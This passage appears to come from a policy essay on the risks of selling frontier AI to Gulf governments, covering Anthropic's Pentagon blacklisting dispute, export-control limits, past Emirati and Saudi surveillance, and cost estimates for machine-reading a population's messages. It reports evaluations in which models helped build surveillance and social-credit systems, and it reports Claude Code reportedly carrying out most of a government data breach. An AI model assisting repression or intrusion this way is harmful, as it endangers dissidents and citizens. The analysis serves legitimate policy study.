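A supplier can also lose a great deal by holding to its limits, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop two of them for its own government. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts the dispute from Anthropic's court petition. The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

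After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which barred defense contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

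Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that restrictions built into Claude would stop it from doing national security work. The dissenting judge did not think the law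 allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

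The dispute was about what the department could demand from Anthropic, not about a breach Anthropic had discovered. The surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected anyone else the department monitored abroad. But the dispute shows how much a government customer can do to a supplier that refuses its demands. A foreign government couldn't use American procurement law, but it could cancel contracts, exclude the company from tenders or pressure its local staff. Anthropic could at least take its case to independent judges, one of whom ruled in its favor, but a supplier in a dispute with a monarchy may not have that option.

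### Why American inspectors follow the chips

BIS checks on foreign buyers mainly at two points. Before BIS approves a license, an officer can visit the buyer to see whether the business is real and its plans plausible. After delivery, an officer can visit again to confirm that the goods are where they should be. If BIS can't complete a check, it can restrict the buyer's access to American goods and eventually blacklist the buyer. An Emirati ministry that buys chips without a license avoids the first kind of check.

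In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad for this work, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. American embassy staff and visiting agents also carry out checks, but they and the officers must handle every kind of controlled goods, from aircraft parts to machine tools.

The known smuggling cases show how hard it is just to keep track of the hardware. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that they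 had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

An inspector can check a chip's serial number and location, but would need a ministry's logs to find out what the ministry asks its model to do. Most governments would see an American official's request for those logs as spying.

The law also gives BIS nothing to control when an official in Abu Dhabi queries a model that runs in Abu Dhabi, because nothing crosses a border. The November rule on remote access applies to companies from China and other embargoed countries that rent computing power, so it doesn't cover a ministry that uses its own servers.

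Washington could use license terms to learn more about actual use. It could require the operator of a foreign data center to keep records of what government customers do and let an independent auditor examine a sample. If the auditor reported only whether the operator had respected the agreed limits, American officials would not have to read another state's files. This would work best in a data center with an American operator, because a ministry using its own servers could decide what to record.

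### Could the rules work without visible enforcement?

Supporters of usage rules can reply that a contract may deter misuse without being enforced, in which case there would be no breach to report. An official may never request a prohibited use if they expect to lose the service or see the project reported in the press. A ministry's lawyers may also stop a plan before the supplier hears of it.

The Anthropic dispute offers some support for this. The Defense Department would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove two limits if it had thought it could ignore them. But it may have worried more about the model's trained refusals than about the contract. Microsoft says it turned down some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in the weeks after October 7, 2023. Suppliers can therefore restrain a government before any misuse, although Microsoft hasn't disclosed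 what it refused.

Unit 8200's conduct is evidence for the other side. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and Israel's own lawyers had warned about foreign courts, yet the unit kept adding to its archive for more than three years. It may have thought Microsoft was unlikely to check. Internal documents from 2023 show that Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years.

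Suppliers could provide better evidence by publishing how many government projects they reject or change each year, and under which rule, without naming the customers. A ministry's internal papers might show that officials dropped a plan because the terms forbade it. Researchers could also study agencies that move from a strict supplier to a looser one, or to an open-weight model on their own servers. If an agency starts forbidden work soon after the move, the old rules had probably prevented it. Israel's shift from Microsoft to Amazon and Google might allow such a comparison, but outsiders would need to know what the military ran on each cloud, and that information is as secret as the archive was before August 2025.

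## How much do these deals add to what a government could already do?

Unit 8200 seems to have moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers within days. A government that can replace a supplier so quickly loses little when the supplier leaves, and may not have gained much from it. The danger of a sovereign AI deal therefore depends on what the government could have used instead.

Added misuse potential is what a deal lets a government do that it otherwise could not do, or could not do as cheaply or as well. For most governments, the realistic alternative to a deal is an open-weight model running on whatever chips they can buy or rent, so that is the right comparison. The term refers only to ability, so a government may gain a lot of added misuse potential and never use it. A government may also keep persecuting people with older tools even if a deal adds no misuse potential.

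The table lists how each part of a deal could help with four kinds of misuse. No government is known to have used a sovereign AI deal in any of these ways.

| Use | Chips and data center | Model | Adaptation | Supplier's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and sorting of citizens | Processing calls and video inside the country | Better judgment on unclear cases | Dialects, slang and local names | Connecting police databases |
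| Censorship and propaganda | Serving a whole population | Fluent text and conversation | The official line and banned subjects | Building the model into schools and ministries |
| Cyber operations | Running many attempts at once | Finding and exploiting flaws | Fewer refusals | Training, and help with hard targets |
| Military targeting | Processing drone video and intercepted calls | Searching and summarizing intelligence | Military vocabulary and formats | Connecting sensors, databases and command systems |

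### What the Gulf states did before the deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia were spying on their critics well before they signed these deals. The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool*, published in December 2019, describes ToTok, an Emirati app on millions of phones. The UAE restricted WhatsApp and Skype, so residents had a reason to install it. American officials who knew of a classified assessment said the Emirati government used the app to follow users' conversations, movements and social connections.

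The messaging app ToTok apparently spied on its users for the UAE without advanced hacking. It tracked people's locations under the pretext of giving them weather forecasts, according to Engadget's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE* (2019). Security researchers told the German broadcaster DW that the app's ordinary design would allow such spying. One of ToTok's founders denied the allegation, but Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

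Accounts differ on whether G42, now OpenAI's main partner in the UAE, was behind the ToTok app. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) names G42 as the developer. Engadget names Breej Holding and reports a suspicion that it was a front for DarkMatter, a cyberintelligence company run by Emirati intelligence officials. The New York Times found that Pax AI, a data-mining firm with links to ToTok, had offices in the same Abu Dhabi building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency.

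DarkMatter also ran Project Raven, in which former American intelligence officers helped the UAE break into the devices of activists, journalists and rival governments. Reuters exposed the project in 2019. One of its tools, Karma, which the UAE had bought from a foreign vendor, could get into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges.

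Both states also appear to have used commercial spyware. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined links texted to the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor. The links would have installed Pegasus, a spying program from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Citizen Lab thought the Emirati government had probably sent them. In 2018 Citizen Lab traced a Pegasus infection on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, to an operator it linked to Saudi Arabia.

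Saudi Arabia also recruited people inside Twitter. American prosecutors charged two former employees with acting as its agents. They said one, Ali Alzabarah, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before he could face trial. A jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022.

All of this happened before the sovereign AI deals, and none of it is evidence that either government has misused them. It does show that both wanted to watch their critics and found ways to do so. They got private messages and data through a popular app, foreign spyware, hired experts and company insiders. A language model doesn't replace any of these, but it could help the governments read what they collect.

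### What would it cost to read everyone's messages?

Suppose a state has 10 million people, roughly the population of the UAE, and can collect 50 short messages from each of them every day. If a message averages 50 tokens, the state has to process

10,000,000 × 50 × 50 = 25 billion tokens a day.

Suppliers charge by the token. At $0.10 per million tokens, roughly the price of a small model, reading all the messages once costs $2,500 a day. At $2 per million, which buys a considerably stronger model, it costs $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, which is less than $2 per citizen.

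The true bill would be somewhat higher, because it would also cover the instructions and the model's answers. Sending 200 tokens of instructions with every message would make the total five times as large, but if an official put 100 messages into each request, the instructions would add only 4 percent. A one-word label for each message would add a little more.

The state could also avoid paying a supplier by running an open-weight model on its own chips. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads. The model that ADNOC uses to study its oil reservoirs has 70 billion weights, according to Gulf News. A model of that size would need about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations a day to read the 25 billion tokens. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the state would need about 100 of these chips. It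 would need about 12 for a model with 8 billion weights.

These are rough figures, and a real system would need spare capacity. Still, the US government approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 much faster chips for G42 in November 2025 alone. Even the threshold in the November 2026 chip rule, about 750 H100s, is several times what this job requires. Export controls can't prevent a government from sorting text if they allow its country any serious AI industry.

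### What would still stand in the way?

A state that can afford the models and get the chips might still lack messages it can read. Apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, which is why ToTok and Pegasus were so valuable. Chips and models don't break that encryption. But a national chatbot could give the state a new source of information, because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their opinions. On a disconnected installation, the state would hold those conversations and could read them.

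The next problem is errors. Suppose that one message in 10,000 interests the police, which makes 50,000 a day. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would add about 5 million false alarms a day, or 100 for every useful message. No police force could read them all. A better model would make fewer errors, and the state could afford to use one on just the flagged messages. At 50 tokens each and $2 per million tokens, rechecking 5 million messages would cost about $500 a day. A government willing to question innocent people could also tolerate more errors than a court would.

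Refusals are the last obstacle, and two tests from 2026 suggest they are a weak one. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public ChatGPT with 55 plainly worded surveillance requests between March and May. They included planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing facial recognition code. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33. Some answers that began with a refusal went on to give detailed instructions.

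In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* used 138 scenarios to test whether five models would help someone gain or abuse political power. When Hall made authoritarian requests openly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. For example, DeepSeek helped design a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorized protests.

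The two studies may have reached seemingly contradictory results for OpenAI's models because their requests differed. Many of Hussain's requests, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could have come from an ordinary engineer, whereas Hall's direct requests made the political purpose clear. They also measured compliance differently. Hussain reviewed every answer by hand but chose the requests to explore the range of possible answers, so 33 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hall used other language models to score the answers and had not yet checked their scores against human ones.

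Hall also ran a version of the test much closer to real government work. He gave the models routine programming jobs inside software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious, and all five did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database and improved a system for flagging criticism of officials. In a rare refusal, Claude declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. A ministry's contractors would mostly send routine requests like these, since people who maintain a database rarely explain what it is for.

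Price matters very little for text, chips matter only if the state has almost none, and model quality matters mostly for accuracy. Model refusals can slow an official who asks openly. The hardest part is getting the data, and the Gulf states had ways to get it before any deal with OpenAI.

### Does AI actually help governments repress people?

Cheap sorting only helps a ruler if it leads to results such as fewer protests. The best evidence that it can comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

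They first showed that police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Departments that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

Measuring whether the technology suppresses unrest is harder, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also happens in a particular place. The weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought, so the researchers could ask whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures with more facial recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

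unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI),

where AI is the amount that the local police had bought by the previous quarter and weather is how much unrest the conditions would normally produce. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, c should be negative. They found b = 0.92 and c = −0.23, which means that one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect.

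The result is more convincing because the researchers found no significant effect on unrest when public banks, hospitals and schools bought facial recognition from the same industry. So the explanation probably isn't just that well-run or technologically advanced places have fewer protests. But the main estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, although it passes with a fuller set of controls. Only the weather was random, not the amount of AI in each prefecture, so some other difference between prefectures might still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

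Facial recognition identifies people in a crowd, which a language model doesn't do, so these numbers don't apply directly to ChatGPT. But facial recognition worked best as part of a larger system, in which police had cameras to supply images and staff to follow up on the results, and the same may be true of language models. A Gulf state with cameras, spyware and a well-funded security service would have much more use for an additional AI model than a government that lacked them.

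### Whom did autocracies buy from?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines the international market for the same technology. It covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The paper compares these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, to account for some countries trading more with each other in general.

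After this adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such bias. Before the adjustment, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of political unrest, and these purchases tended to coincide with less fair elections and a more biased press. Mature democracies showed neither pattern.

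The data come largely from company announcements of deals, such as a Chinese company's sale to Saudi Arabia, so they record sales but not how the police used the products. American companies may have kept some sales to autocracies quiet, but Beraja and colleagues got very similar results for China when they excluded American exports from the comparison.

This finding supports the argument that Chinese suppliers would fill any gap left by American ones, at least for facial recognition. An autocracy that wanted such a system after a wave of protests could buy one from a Chinese supplier, so an American company that also offered it would have added little. The data end in 2021, before governments could buy frontier language models from anyone and before the United States began promising Gulf states hundreds of thousands of chips. The American numbers might be different in a similar study of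 the years after 2025 that counted those sales.

### Censorship and propaganda

A national version could add more to a government's ability to limit criticism than to its ability to conduct surveillance, because adapting the model can directly change what it says about the government. But models already avoid criticizing some governments without any deal. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared requests for politically critical material about ten countries. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14 percent of requests about the five that don't. The requests came from Australia, so no local law required the refusals.

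The models still answered most requests about the restrictive countries, so this falls far short of reliable censorship. A government that wants a model to refuse consistently has to adapt it. Choosing a Chinese model is a poor substitute, because its refusals largely reflect China's concerns. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the country. The Chinese-built models refused much more often when the activity took place in China than when it took place abroad or in an invented country. They were also cautious about requests to organize people, even peacefully and in support of the government. An Emirati ministry that used one of these models might find that it refuses too many requests about China and too few about the UAE.

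A chatbot's usefulness for propaganda depends mainly on whether it can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about political issues. Post-training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

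These results mean an American deal adds less, because a government can post-train an open-weight model itself. In the same study, post-training made a small open model about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The participants had also agreed to a conversation and received payment for it, whereas citizens can ignore a ministry's chatbot, and those who distrust the government may distrust its chatbot too.

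A sovereign deal could give a government an audience that its own product couldn't easily attract. People already use ChatGPT for homework, letters and medical questions. If a version that follows the official line had a familiar name and the best available model, more people would probably use it than would switch to a state-built chatbot, and they would see the official line while asking about other things. OpenAI's promises are meant to prevent this in the public ChatGPT. The risk is greatest where a government offers its own version to the public and restricts the alternatives, as the UAE did with WhatsApp and Skype before ToTok became popular.

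### Cyber operations

Hacking depends much more on having the best model than sorting messages does. An open-weight model that sorts messages almost as well as the leading one saves a police force most of the work, but a slightly weaker model may fail to find a way into a well-defended network. Mythos 5.1's lead over Claude Opus 5 in the Firefox test shows how much models can differ in hacking ability.

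Recent cases show that attackers can get a frontier model to do a large part of an attack through ordinary accounts, without a government contract. Besides the campaign that Anthropic traced to Chinese state hackers, Hussain cites reports that someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on over 100 million people. The tool reportedly planned and carried out most of the operation. Attackers who use ordinary accounts risk losing them when the supplier notices. A government with an authorized relaxed-policy version would face less of that risk, because its hacking requests would look like the work the version was meant for.

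The UAE had to hire Americans for Project Raven because it didn't have enough skilled people of its own. A model that does the work of a good hacker would remove much of that need. It would also remove a safeguard, because people can refuse an order or talk to a reporter. Unrestricted access to a frontier cyber model would therefore probably add more misuse potential than any other part of a deal.

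The known Gulf deals don't include such access. ADNOC gets help from Daybreak Blue, whose models still refuse nearly all advanced attack requests. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that the agreement also covers staff training and joint development of AI tools. Some of what ADNOC's staff learn about defending an oil company could be useful to a government hacker, but so could almost any cybersecurity course.

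### Military targeting

Armies used AI to choose targets long before they had chatbots. Hussain describes an American program called SKYNET that analyzed the communication records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who might be linked to terrorism. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began with Google in 2017, recognized objects in drone footage. Google left in 2019 after its employees protested, but the project continued.

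Language models have since been added to these systems. Investigations into an American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 reported that the Maven Smart System, now supplied by the American company Palantir, included a language model for searching and summarizing intelligence reports. Hussain stresses that the extent of its use remains unclear, so the case doesn't show that the model contributed to the strike. Such a model can help because analysts have far more reports than they can read, but a summary that leaves out a doubt or an old address could affect what they decide to bomb.

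For an army, chips and staff would add the most. Video takes much more computing power to process than text, and an army would rather not send its video abroad. The July 2026 rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy the necessary servers without a license. An army also needs skilled engineers to connect its drones, databases and command systems, much as Unit 8200 had help from Microsoft's engineers in setting up its archive. The language model matters less, since the army could summarize its reports with an open-weight model. The UAE bombed targets in Iran in 2026, but there is no public evidence that it used a model from one of these deals to select them.

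### Could a government get the same thing elsewhere?

Critics of restrictions argue that the deals add almost nothing, because governments can download a model nearly as good as the American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best private ones on average. Many of them are Chinese, and any ministry can retrain them. Governments also used language technology to control people before frontier chatbots were available. Hussain describes Russia's Oculus system, which automatically detects and suppresses forbidden content and monitors people who share it, and Iranian agencies' reported use of software to estimate public opinion from text.

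The Gulf states also have their own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, has published its Falcon models since 2023. ADNOC has its reservoir model, and Saudi Arabia has ALLaM. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. An Emirati agency that wanted to label citizens' posts by attitude toward the government could use any of several models without asking an American company.

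A government can already sort large amounts of text without one of these deals, because the job is cheap, takes few chips, and doesn't need the best model. The same is mostly true of propaganda. A supplier is still right to refuse to rank dissidents, but its refusal is unlikely to prevent the ranking.

The objection is weaker for frontier cyber work, although Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 can already do some of it. Even a few months' lead matters in hacking, because defenders can find the same flaws once everyone has an equally good model. Each new model renews the advantage, so a government with continuous early access would stay ahead of one that waits for open weights.

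Downloading a model does not replace having a large number of chips. A ministry needs few chips to read text, but many more to analyze video from a whole city's cameras, run thousands of hacking agents at once, or train a strong model without foreign help. Even the UAE's best-known national model relied on American hardware: Falcon's developers trained their biggest version, with 180 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Huawei could not have supplied a very large Gulf data center in 2025. Chips also remain useful for years, whereas today's best model will soon have free competitors. Over time, the hardware may therefore add more to a government's capacity for misuse than the model that came with it.

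The deals also provide expert support, which a government doesn't get by downloading a model's weights. A police force with only the weights would still have to work out how to join ten incompatible databases and check whether the results are any good. OpenAI, Microsoft and their local partners send people who know how to do this. These experts may work only on permits and oil fields, but the government's own staff learn from them, and an agency can apply the same skills to other projects. It is hard to say how much this adds, since a rich government can also hire consultants.

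### Would governments behave worse without an American supplier?

The human rights argument for selling to these governments is that without an American supplier they might use a model with no limits. Hall's results offer some support for this, because the American models he tested, except Grok, resisted most or all of the openly authoritarian requests that DeepSeek usually accepted. But Humain and xAI plan to use Grok across Saudi Arabia.

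Foreign employees may restrain a government more than refusals do. Reuters learned much of what it knew about Project Raven from Lori Stroud, a former US National Security Agency analyst who had worked on it. She turned against the project after discovering that it was spying on Americans. Microsoft employees also helped reporters learn about the Israeli archive. In both cases, though, Americans had first helped build the system, and the public did not hear about it for several years.

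The argument also depends on a government using one supplier for everything, but governments can use several. An interior ministry can use ChatGPT to draft letters and an open-weight model on its own servers to rank critics. OpenAI's rules would apply only to the letters. The ministry would lose nothing by obeying them, and OpenAI could truthfully report that it had seen no misuse.

A supplier can restrain a government only in work that the supplier can see and for which its model is clearly better than the alternatives. Frontier hacking through the supplier's own cloud meets both conditions, so OpenAI and Anthropic have real influence there as long as they keep the weights and their logs. A ministry that sorts citizens' messages on its own servers doesn't need a clearly better model, and the supplier can't see the work. Nvidia can't restrain governments this way through its chips, because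 it doesn't see what its customers run on them.
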